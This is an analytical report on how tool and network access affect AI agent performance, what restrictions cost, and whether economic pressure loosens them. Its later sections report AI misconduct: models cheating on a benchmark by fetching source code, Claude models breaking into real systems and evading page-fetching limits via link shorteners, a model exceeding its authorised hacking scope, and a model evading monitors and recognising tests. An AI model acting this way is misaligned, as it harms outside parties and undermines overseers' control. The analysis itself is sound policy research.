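The position of the peak also depends on the harness. When Bellam replaced the basic tools with a plain command line, the specialised tools added 12.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 10.2 for the 32-billion-parameter model, four times the larger model's gain in the main experiment. The larger model found the right code less than half as often with the plain command line as with the purpose-built text search, so it had more to gain from extra help. A model of this size hardly needs specialised search only if its basic search is good, as it was in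 the main experiment.

Other research on coding agents is also mixed. Bellam cites one study in which a tool for navigating code helped the largest model most, and another in which the harm from an unnecessary tool did not vary consistently with model size. Gu and colleagues found similarly mixed results with phone agents. Extra tools helped GPT-5.3 Codex a great deal but did almost nothing for a model with a similar score.

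## How much of the gain survives when access is restricted?

Most of the comparisons so far are between full access and none. A developer or employer can also choose something in between, such as a sandbox without network access or a browser that can read pages but not submit forms. The table lists the main levels of access, roughly from least to most.

| Access | What the model can do | What stays out of reach |
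|---|---|---|
| No tools | Answer from memory and the prompt | Exact computation, lookups and actions |
| Code without a network | Run programs on supplied files | Facts and software not already in the sandbox |
| Fixed document collection | Search a stored set of documents | Anything missing from the set or newer than it |
| Read-only web | Read any public page | Changes to outside systems |
| Approved list of sites | Read and act on chosen sites | Every other site |
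| Actions with approval | Propose changes that a person accepts or rejects | Changes while nobody is available to approve them |
| Free action | Make changes directly | – |

The order is only approximate, since an approved list covers fewer sites than read-only access but may allow the model to do more on them. To measure what a restriction leaves, one needs three scores for the same model and tasks:

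share of gain kept = (restricted score − no-tools score) / (full-access score − no-tools score).

Bellam's experiment on finding code to change includes all three scores. With basic tools but no specialised search, the 32-billion-parameter model kept 84% of its total gain (12.8 of 15.3 points), while the 4-billion-parameter model kept 30% (4.3 of 14.3). Most of the experiments below lack at least one of these scores, so they seldom give an exact percentage.

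### Code without a network

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives models a working program and its documentation and asks them to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 original programs range from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Models work in a sandbox without internet access, where they can run the original program but cannot read its code. Hidden tests check whether the new program gives the same results.

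In May 2026, none of the nine models tested rebuilt any program perfectly. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. In September, Anthropic reported results on 166 of the programs, without the six-hour time limit. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5.

The 87.6% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of programs finished, and a program that fails one important test may be useless. There is no matching score with network access, so the figure can't be used to calculate how much of the gain survives without it. It does show that a strong model can pass most of the tests on a large programming job offline.

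One reason is that the sandbox already contains most of the information the task requires. Four models that Yang and colleagues analysed used 23% to 34% of their actions to run or examine the original program. Memory may also help, since the original programs are open-source and models may have seen their code in training. To test this, the researchers made models write in a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose for all three GPT models, so the test doesn't show how much memory contributes.

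Yang and colleagues also gave four models network access while still telling them not to cheat. Nine AI judges reviewed each run. A majority flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini, mostly because the model had looked up the source code. These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the first three models.

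Scores from such runs would mix programming with copying. In ordinary work, however, reusing open-source code is often sensible, and a model without a network has to write its own. ProgramBench therefore does not measure part of what a programmer would lose offline. A programmer offline also loses the ability to install software, which was the main use of outside resources on chemistry questions in Cheng and colleagues' sandbox. Developers can probably avoid much of that loss by installing common libraries in advance.

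For desktop tasks, OpenAI reports scores on the part of *OSWorld 2.0* that works without internet access. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.6% on the full set and 70.2% on the offline part, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.6% and 65.7%. The runs used different settings, and in some cases different releases of the tasks, so these small differences mean little.

The offline part of OSWorld 2.0 omits the tasks that need a network, so even a perfectly matched comparison would not measure how much cutting the network lowers a model's score. Epoch AI found that about 10% of tasks in the original OSWorld rely on live data from the internet. Suppose the same share applied to OSWorld 2.0 and a model scored 70% on every kind of task. It would still score 70% on the offline part. If it had to attempt every task without a network, and failed all those that needed one,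 it would score 63%.

The imitation email and banking sites in *OSWorld 2.0* work without the internet, but a user's real inbox or bank account has no such offline copy.

### A fixed collection of documents

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with 100,195 stored documents. They had OpenAI's o3 find pages that supported the known answer to each of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. Student annotators checked and corrected this evidence, and 830 questions remained. The team then added distracting pages, which they found by searching for parts of each question. The average question has about six supporting documents and 76 distracting ones.

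Models could search the collection repeatedly, and each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. The table compares BM25, which matches words, with a neural search program that matches meaning. For two models, it also gives the score with all the supporting documents in the prompt.

| Model | BM25 | Neural search | Supporting documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
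| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

With the weaker search program, GPT-5 kept 80% of its score, while GPT-4.1 kept only 41%. GPT-5 ran more than 20 searches per question, compared with about ten for GPT-4.1, so it had more chances to recover from a bad result. As in Bellam's experiment, the stronger model lost less performance with weaker tools.

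GPT-4.1 did far better with the right documents in its prompt than with either search program. A model without search can therefore do very well if a person finds the documents, but finding them takes time. The annotators spent more than 400 hours on about 1,000 questions, or roughly 24 minutes each, even though they already had the answers and evidence suggested by o3.

Enlarging the document collection can lower or raise a model's score. When Chen and colleagues expanded theirs about a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score with neural search fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, probably because there were more irrelevant documents to confuse the model. Its score with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%.

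These scores come from a collection built to contain the answers, but a company's archive or a general library may not contain them. *CORE* (2026) uses two sets of BrowseComp questions matched to more general collections. One has 232 questions with evidence in a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The other has 57 questions matched to ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens built independently of the questions. If these were the only questions answerable from the collections, Wikipedia would cover 18% of BrowseComp and ClimbMix 7% of BrowseComp-Plus. The true figures may be higher, since the people who built the sets may not have found or checked every match.

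Poor coverage matters because, as *LiveBrowseComp* found, searching a collection without the right documents can be worse than not searching. Let k be the share of questions that a collection covers, s the model's score on those questions, b its score on the others and p0 its score without search. Searching the collection helps only if

k × s + (1 − k) × b > p0, or k > (p0 − b) / (s − b).

The results in *LiveBrowseComp* allow a rough estimate of the coverage needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 22.5% without search, 7.0% when the supporting documents were missing and 69.8% with the live web. Using the live-web score for s, a collection would have to cover about 25% of the questions to be worth searching. For MiniMax M2.5, which scored 44.5%, 8.0% and 73.0%, the threshold is 56%. MiniMax needs higher coverage because it answers more questions correctly without search, so its score falls further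 when the supporting documents are missing. The thresholds would be lower for a model that kept its original answer when it found no evidence.

### Reading the web and using approved sites

Read-only access should preserve nearly all the benefit of browsing on factual questions, because answering them requires no changes to any website. Anthropic's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, which limited the addresses a model could open, approximate this condition, and Fable 5.1 still gained 4.1 points from tools. Measuring the restriction's effect on this gain would require running the same test without it.

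Blocking a few sites also seems to lower scores only slightly. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, the score on HLE fell by half a point. An approved list is much stricter because it blocks every site not on it. Its effect depends on what it covers, as with a fixed collection, but the approved pages stay up to date.

The recent facts in *LiveBrowseComp* came from six public sources, including databases of films, software vulnerabilities and earthquakes. A model limited to those six could look up many of them, but would often miss the other pages a question requires. Limiting a model to an approved list of sources therefore probably works well when the sources needed are known, as in checking a company's software for newly reported vulnerabilities, and poorly for open-ended research.

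### Actions that need approval

On an action-only task, read-only access keeps none of the gain. Approval requests restore the model's ability to do the work, but they take up a person's time and can hold up the task. Suppose a task needs n approvals, each takes t hours to check, and an hour of the person's time costs w. If the person wrongly rejects a correct action with probability r, then

cost of checking = w × n × t

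chance that no correct action is rejected = (1 − r)^n.

The number of actions that need approval greatly affects both the delay and the chance of a wrongful rejection. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task. Approving every call at ten seconds each would take 53 minutes, more than half the time a skilled person needs for the median task. If 2% of correct actions were wrongly rejected, nearly every task would have at least one blocked. If only five important actions needed approval, at a minute each, checking would take five minutes, and at the same error rate 90% of tasks would have no wrongful rejection. Even when a correct action is blocked, the model may find another way to finish the task.

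Some tasks have a natural point for user approval. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent does most of the work by selecting a hotel suite, then stops before the user enters personal details and makes the final decision.

Waiting for a reply can take longer than the check itself. GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. If it had to stop five times and wait ten minutes for each reply, the total would rise to 90 minutes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can ask a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer, which shortens the delay.

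OpenAI's safety checks also sometimes pause legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review an action, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI acknowledges these interruptions but does not report how often they happen.

Accepting every one of an agent's requests takes time and stops none of its mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work completed. A high acceptance rate could mean that the agent is usually right or that people have stopped reading the requests. Including some requests that a careful person should reject would help tell the two apart.

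Automatic review avoids the wait for a human reviewer. In OpenAI's safety test for computer use, Auto-review lowered the failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer Astra, which failed far less often without review. These figures do not count the correct actions that Auto-review blocked, so they measure the benefit of review but not this drawback.

### Safety filters on the same model

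Another kind of restriction limits what a model may do with its tools. Claude Fable is Claude Mythos with stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology, so comparing the two gives a direct estimate of how much those filters lower performance. When a filter is triggered, a different Claude model usually takes over. The table combines figures from R&D World and Anthropic.

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Difference (points) |
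|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The filters barely lowered scores on the two SWE-bench tests of software repair and on ordinary desktop tasks. They lowered scores on command-line work by 3 to 5 points, but Fable still scored more than 90% as high as Mythos there. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the 5.1-point difference to cybersecurity filters acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is plausible, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 concentrates on subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology, and Anthropic says its filters block some harmless work as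 a precaution. The biology filters may also have contributed.

The filters probably had no effect on most runs but greatly lowered scores on a minority. According to Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench triggered a refusal and passed to Opus 4.8 partway through. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If it had matched that score on the runs it took over, and Mythos 5 would have averaged 88.0% on them, the filters would have lowered the overall score by about 1.1 points. The measured drop was 3.7 points, or about 18 points per affected run. The refusals may have occurred mainly on tasks that are hard for Opus 4.8, or changing models midway may itself lower scores. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

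On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap between Mythos and Fable grew from about 3 points to 5.1 in one generation, but this is too little evidence to establish a trend. Each of the four scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 2-point change in the gap has a standard error of nearly 4. As a share of Mythos's score, the gap barely changed, from about 7% to 8%. Anthropic had also adjusted the filters to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, so the restriction was not the same in both generations.

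There is still reason to expect the loss to grow, because each interruption loses more if the main model improves and the model that takes over stays the same. To test this, Anthropic would have to run several generations of the main model on the same tasks with the same filters and the same replacement model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, again share an underlying model and could provide another comparison.

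### Which tasks lose the most?

Restricting network access should take away little of the gain on calculation tasks, because a program needs only an interpreter and its data. The same is true of measuring charts, because the tools work on an image the model already has.

Document work also needs little outside access when someone supplies the files. Fable 5.1 answered 80.2% of the full OfficeQA set correctly when it had the text of the old US Treasury bulletins and could run code in a sandbox. Self-contained programming also needs little outside access if the sandbox has the necessary libraries and a way to test the result, but restricting access removes more of the gain when the best solution is to reuse code from elsewhere.

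Models researching older facts can keep much of the gain with a good fixed collection of documents. For questions about current information, they need at least read access to live sites, because the collection goes out of date and they cannot fill the gap from memory.

Restricting access reduces the gain most for work in live accounts, because a model that can only read an account cannot complete a task that requires changing it. If the tasks in AutomationBench were real work, a read-only rule would have stopped the best model from completing about 10 of every 100 tasks in April 2026 and 41 in September. Requiring approval for important changes could let the model complete most of those tasks, provided someone is there to respond.

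## Do the gains create economic pressure to loosen restrictions?

A company whose agents may read business accounts but not change them gives up work that a competitor's agents could do. The argument that this creates pressure to widen access has four steps:

1. Access raises what a model can do.
2. The extra performance earns or saves money.
3. The amount at stake grows as models improve.
4. Companies that grant more access win business from those that don't, so the others follow.

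Benchmarks support the claim that access raises performance, most clearly on action-only tasks. The gain from tools has shrunk on exam questions but grown on business and command-line tasks. Benchmarks cannot establish whether better performance earns a company money, or whether competition then forces other companies to follow.

### Tool AI and agent AI

The argument is older than today's agents. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting what Karnofsky called "tool AI". "Tool" here means a whole AI system, not a program that a model calls. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but leaves the driving to the user.

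In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that action and its likely consequences, whereas an agent carries it out. Most software keeps calculating separate from acting, so its programmers can stop after the calculation. Karnofsky expected a very advanced tool to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

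Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies that people will choose agents anyway. One reason is that they want results more than advice, just as a driver wants directions only in order to arrive. Another is that requiring a person to approve each action slows everything down. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If human oversight causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed.

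The same law makes it more tempting to skip human checks as models get faster. Suppose a model takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check shortens the job from 10 hours to 9, so output rises by 11%. If a newer model needs only 0.9 hours, skipping the check shortens the job from 1.9 hours to 0.9 and more than doubles output, even if the new model's work is no better. This applies fully only when the next job has to wait for the check, as in trading, where a delayed decision is worthless. If a company can start the next job during the check, or hire more people to check, it loses much less time and the check mainly costs it wages.

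Branwen adds that overseers can make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. The human partners at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Chess is a favourable case for removing the person because the rules are exact and a bad move harms nothing outside the game. Branwen also mentions a less favourable case, the trading firm Knight Capital. With few people involved in each decision, a firm like this may not find and stop a fault before losses grow.

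Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look up, what to run and what to learn from can reach better answers. An agent that has learned when not to act should never do worse than a tool. But an agent can search the web or run programs in a sandbox without being able to change outside systems, so this part of the argument supports code execution and read access much more than freedom to act.

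Branwen accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there". This claim is hard to refute, because any restriction that survives could be one that has resisted the pressure so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims more specifically that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The strength of the pressure depends on how much money access brings in and how much harm it risks.

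### From performance to money

The best test would be to give some workers an agent that can act, give others the same model limited to making suggestions, and compare how much work each group finishes. METR's trials with software developers are broader, because they compare having AI tools with having none.

In the earlier trial, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. According to Dubach (2026), they believed AI had made them 20% faster. METR began another experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the measured benefit was probably too small.

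Suppose AI cuts working time by 30% for half of all developers and by 10% for the other half, an average of 20%. If two thirds of the first group decline to join a trial and everyone else takes part, the trial will measure an average cut of 15%. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. However, in the passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

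The refusals to work without these tools are some evidence of pressure, since an employer who took the tools away would probably meet the same reluctance. But the 2025 trial shows that people can value a tool that slows them down, so demand for access may grow without a matching gain in output. In the short run, pressure on a company depends on how much its customers and staff believe access is worth.

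### Porting Bun in 11 days

A large programming job shows more directly how valuable access to a working environment can be. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the agents translated it in 11 days under the supervision of Sumner, who created Bun.

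Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Once the files were translated, the agents repeatedly compiled the program, ran the tests and fixed what failed, until the whole test suite passed on six platforms. Up to 64 copies worked at once.

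None of the code worked when the agents finished the first drafts, so the job depended on the agents being able to compile and test it. Without command-line access for them, Sumner would have had to run each build and paste the errors back. Approving every change by hand was also impractical, because the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at peak. The final change added just over a million lines, which would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read once at 500 lines an hour.

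Still, the agents needed access only to the project's files, a compiler and test machines, not to customers' accounts. Sumner also made them more useful by tightening their permissions. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes in a shared folder. Sumner banned those commands, along with slow ones, and the work resumed.

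The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the project about a year. At $200,000 per engineer, the apparent saving would be $435,000, minus the cost of Sumner's time. But Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, partly because it would have had to stop other work on Bun for a year. Withholding access would therefore forgo the value of the improved program minus the cost of producing it, and Sumner does not estimate what the improved program is worth.

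The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, while the new version fixes 128 bugs from the previous release. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in an installed copy. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so this is partly a company's account of its own product. The job was also unusually suitable because, unlike most business tasks, it came with an old program that defined the correct behaviour and more than a million automated checks that could detect departures from it.

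### Limits on the return

Even a large gain on one part of a job may do little for the whole. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If writing code takes 30% of the total time (f = 0.30), writing it twice as fast makes the whole process 18% faster. Writing it instantly makes the process 43% faster, because design, review and everything else still take as long as before.

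This limit weakens the case for giving a model more ways to write code, but it is a reason to let the model do the rest of the work, because an agent that can also run tests, answer bug reports and release new versions affects a larger share of the process. Each of these jobs requires wider access than writing code does, so the next request for looser rules may be for whichever remaining step is slowest.

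Organisations also take time to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Consistent with this, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

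The McKinsey figure measures how many companies see an effect, not how large it is, so it could stay flat while those companies' profits from AI grew. Competition may also lead companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, which would leave profits unchanged. Some companies may have seen no effect because they give their AI systems so little access. The figure is a reason to doubt that most companies are already losing much profit by keeping restrictions, but it does not measure what they would gain by lifting them.

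### What access can cost

Expected harm is a reason to keep restrictions despite the economic pressure, and several incidents in 2026 made that harm more concrete. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards and had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

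Fortune (2026) reports that a software package from one of the tests was online for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which allowed Claude to obtain and use the company's credentials. In another test, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. None of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them.

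Some tests include internet access on purpose. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with several such cases said the access was meant to give evaluators a realistic picture of what the models could do. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models took 19 actions aimed at hacking outside parties.

Milder incidents followed in ordinary evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement on some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic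 judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the July cases.

Even so, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut-off will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic gave up some realism, since tests with stored pages cannot measure how a model handles sites that change or respond to it.

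This is a clear case of a developer tightening a restriction despite the drawbacks. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do when paying customers want access, because the cut-off applied to Anthropic's own evaluations, not the agents it sells. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for GPT-6 Astra, to strengthen isolation, network controls and other safeguards. That pause probably had a more direct commercial cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both companies were slowing or pausing some training and releases by September, but neither was stopping.

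### Are newer models safe enough to trust with more?

Access becomes more attractive if models misuse it less often. In OpenAI's computer-use safety test, Astra failed 2.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that in a test with a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

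Both tests used situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, and the improvement was smaller on work closer to normal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If that ratio also held for customers, doubling the number of tasks given to agents would bring the total number of serious incidents back to its previous level.

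Agents that read web pages or email face another risk, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. About two in a thousand attempts like those in the test would get through, down from 38, so an attacker who can try thousands of times may still succeed.

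OpenAI cautions in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability. In its tests, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* cites outside tests in which the UK AI Security Institute still saw Astra go beyond a clearly stated scope in a minority of cases. It also cites Apollo Research's finding that Astra recognised much more often than Sol that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will fail more often in use than in tests.

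### When does loosening pay?

Let F be the value forgone per task under a restriction, q the added probability of a harmful failure when the restriction is lifted, d the average damage from such a failure, and m the added cost of monitoring. Loosening pays if

F > q × d + m.

As models improve, F may rise, and q seems to be falling. But d can rise too, because a more capable model can do more damage when something goes wrong. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI now monitors all customer tool use with Astra and says this takes significant computing power.

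Suppose access is worth $50 per task, costs $5 to monitor, and causes an average of $500 of damage on 2% of tasks. The expected cost is $15 per task, so loosening restrictions is profitable. Adding a one-in-a-million chance per task of a $100 million accident would raise the expected cost to $115, which is more than the access is worth.

Testing alone can hardly settle whether such an accident is possible. If a model completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Even 54,000 tasks without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 18,000, far above one in a million. Limiting the damage is often more practical than proving that failures are rare. A spending cap, a sandbox or required approval for a few important actions can lower d while preserving much of F, so partial access will often be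 the best choice.

### Why a company may decide differently

A company weighs its own costs and benefits. If it pays for a share s of the damage, its expected cost is s × q × d + m. In the rare-accident example, a company that bears a tenth of the damage expects to pay $11 for it and $5 for monitoring. If it keeps the full $50 of value, it gains $34 per task by loosening the restriction, while society loses $65.

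The July incidents show how s can be small. The damage fell on organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. None of them had detected the intrusions, and a victim who does not know about an intrusion cannot ask for compensation. Anthropic informed the organisations it could reach, but a less careful company might not look for the damage.

A company can also be more cautious than society would want, because customers keep part of the value that access creates. If access creates $50 of value, but the developer earns only $20 of it and expects to pay $30 in damages, the developer will refuse access even though society would gain $20. Reputation can have the same effect, since a developer may lose many customers after one widely reported failure.

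Competition changes the calculation again. The table gives one company's profit in an invented example with two similar companies.

| | Rival keeps restrictions | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps restrictions | 10 | 4 |
| Company loosens | 13 | 9 |

The company earns more by loosening its restrictions, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both loosen and earn 9 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their restrictions. An agreement to keep the restrictions would help them if each could verify that the other was complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the public letter Pacing the Frontier, but a letter is much weaker than an agreement that each side can verify.

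The example assumes that access mostly moves customers from one company to the other. If access leads to work that nobody would otherwise have done, as with the Bun rewrite, both companies could earn 15 by loosening restrictions. They would have no reason to regret doing so, and the only conflict would be with the outsiders who bear some of the risk.

Developers take their rivals' decisions into account. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety policy so that it would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk". This policy concerned releasing models, not the tools they may use, but the competitive reasoning is the same. OpenAI also said only that it would consider such a release. When OpenAI released Astra, its safety overview pointed to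 stronger protections and did not mention competitors.

### Is access widening?

OpenAI gave its products more freedom to act in September 2026. It presented Astra as a model that can fill in online forms and update customer records, and later that month it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It also tightened some controls. Astra launched with monitoring of all tool use and refused advanced cybersecurity work, though OpenAI planned to relax the cybersecurity restriction for defenders within weeks. Business customers could not use Astra until an administrator turned it on.

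Inside the companies, network access became stricter. Anthropic took its evaluations off the live web, and OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until the work complied. These changes are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the decision rule, since paying customers make access more valuable and the tests with safeguards switched off had produced some of the worst incidents.

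They also show only what developers offer or forbid, not what customers allow. A better measure would be the share of agent sessions that can reach the open internet, change live accounts or act without approval, counted the same way every few months. If competition is driving the change, that share should rise fastest in industries where rivals already use agents and agents do the most valuable work.
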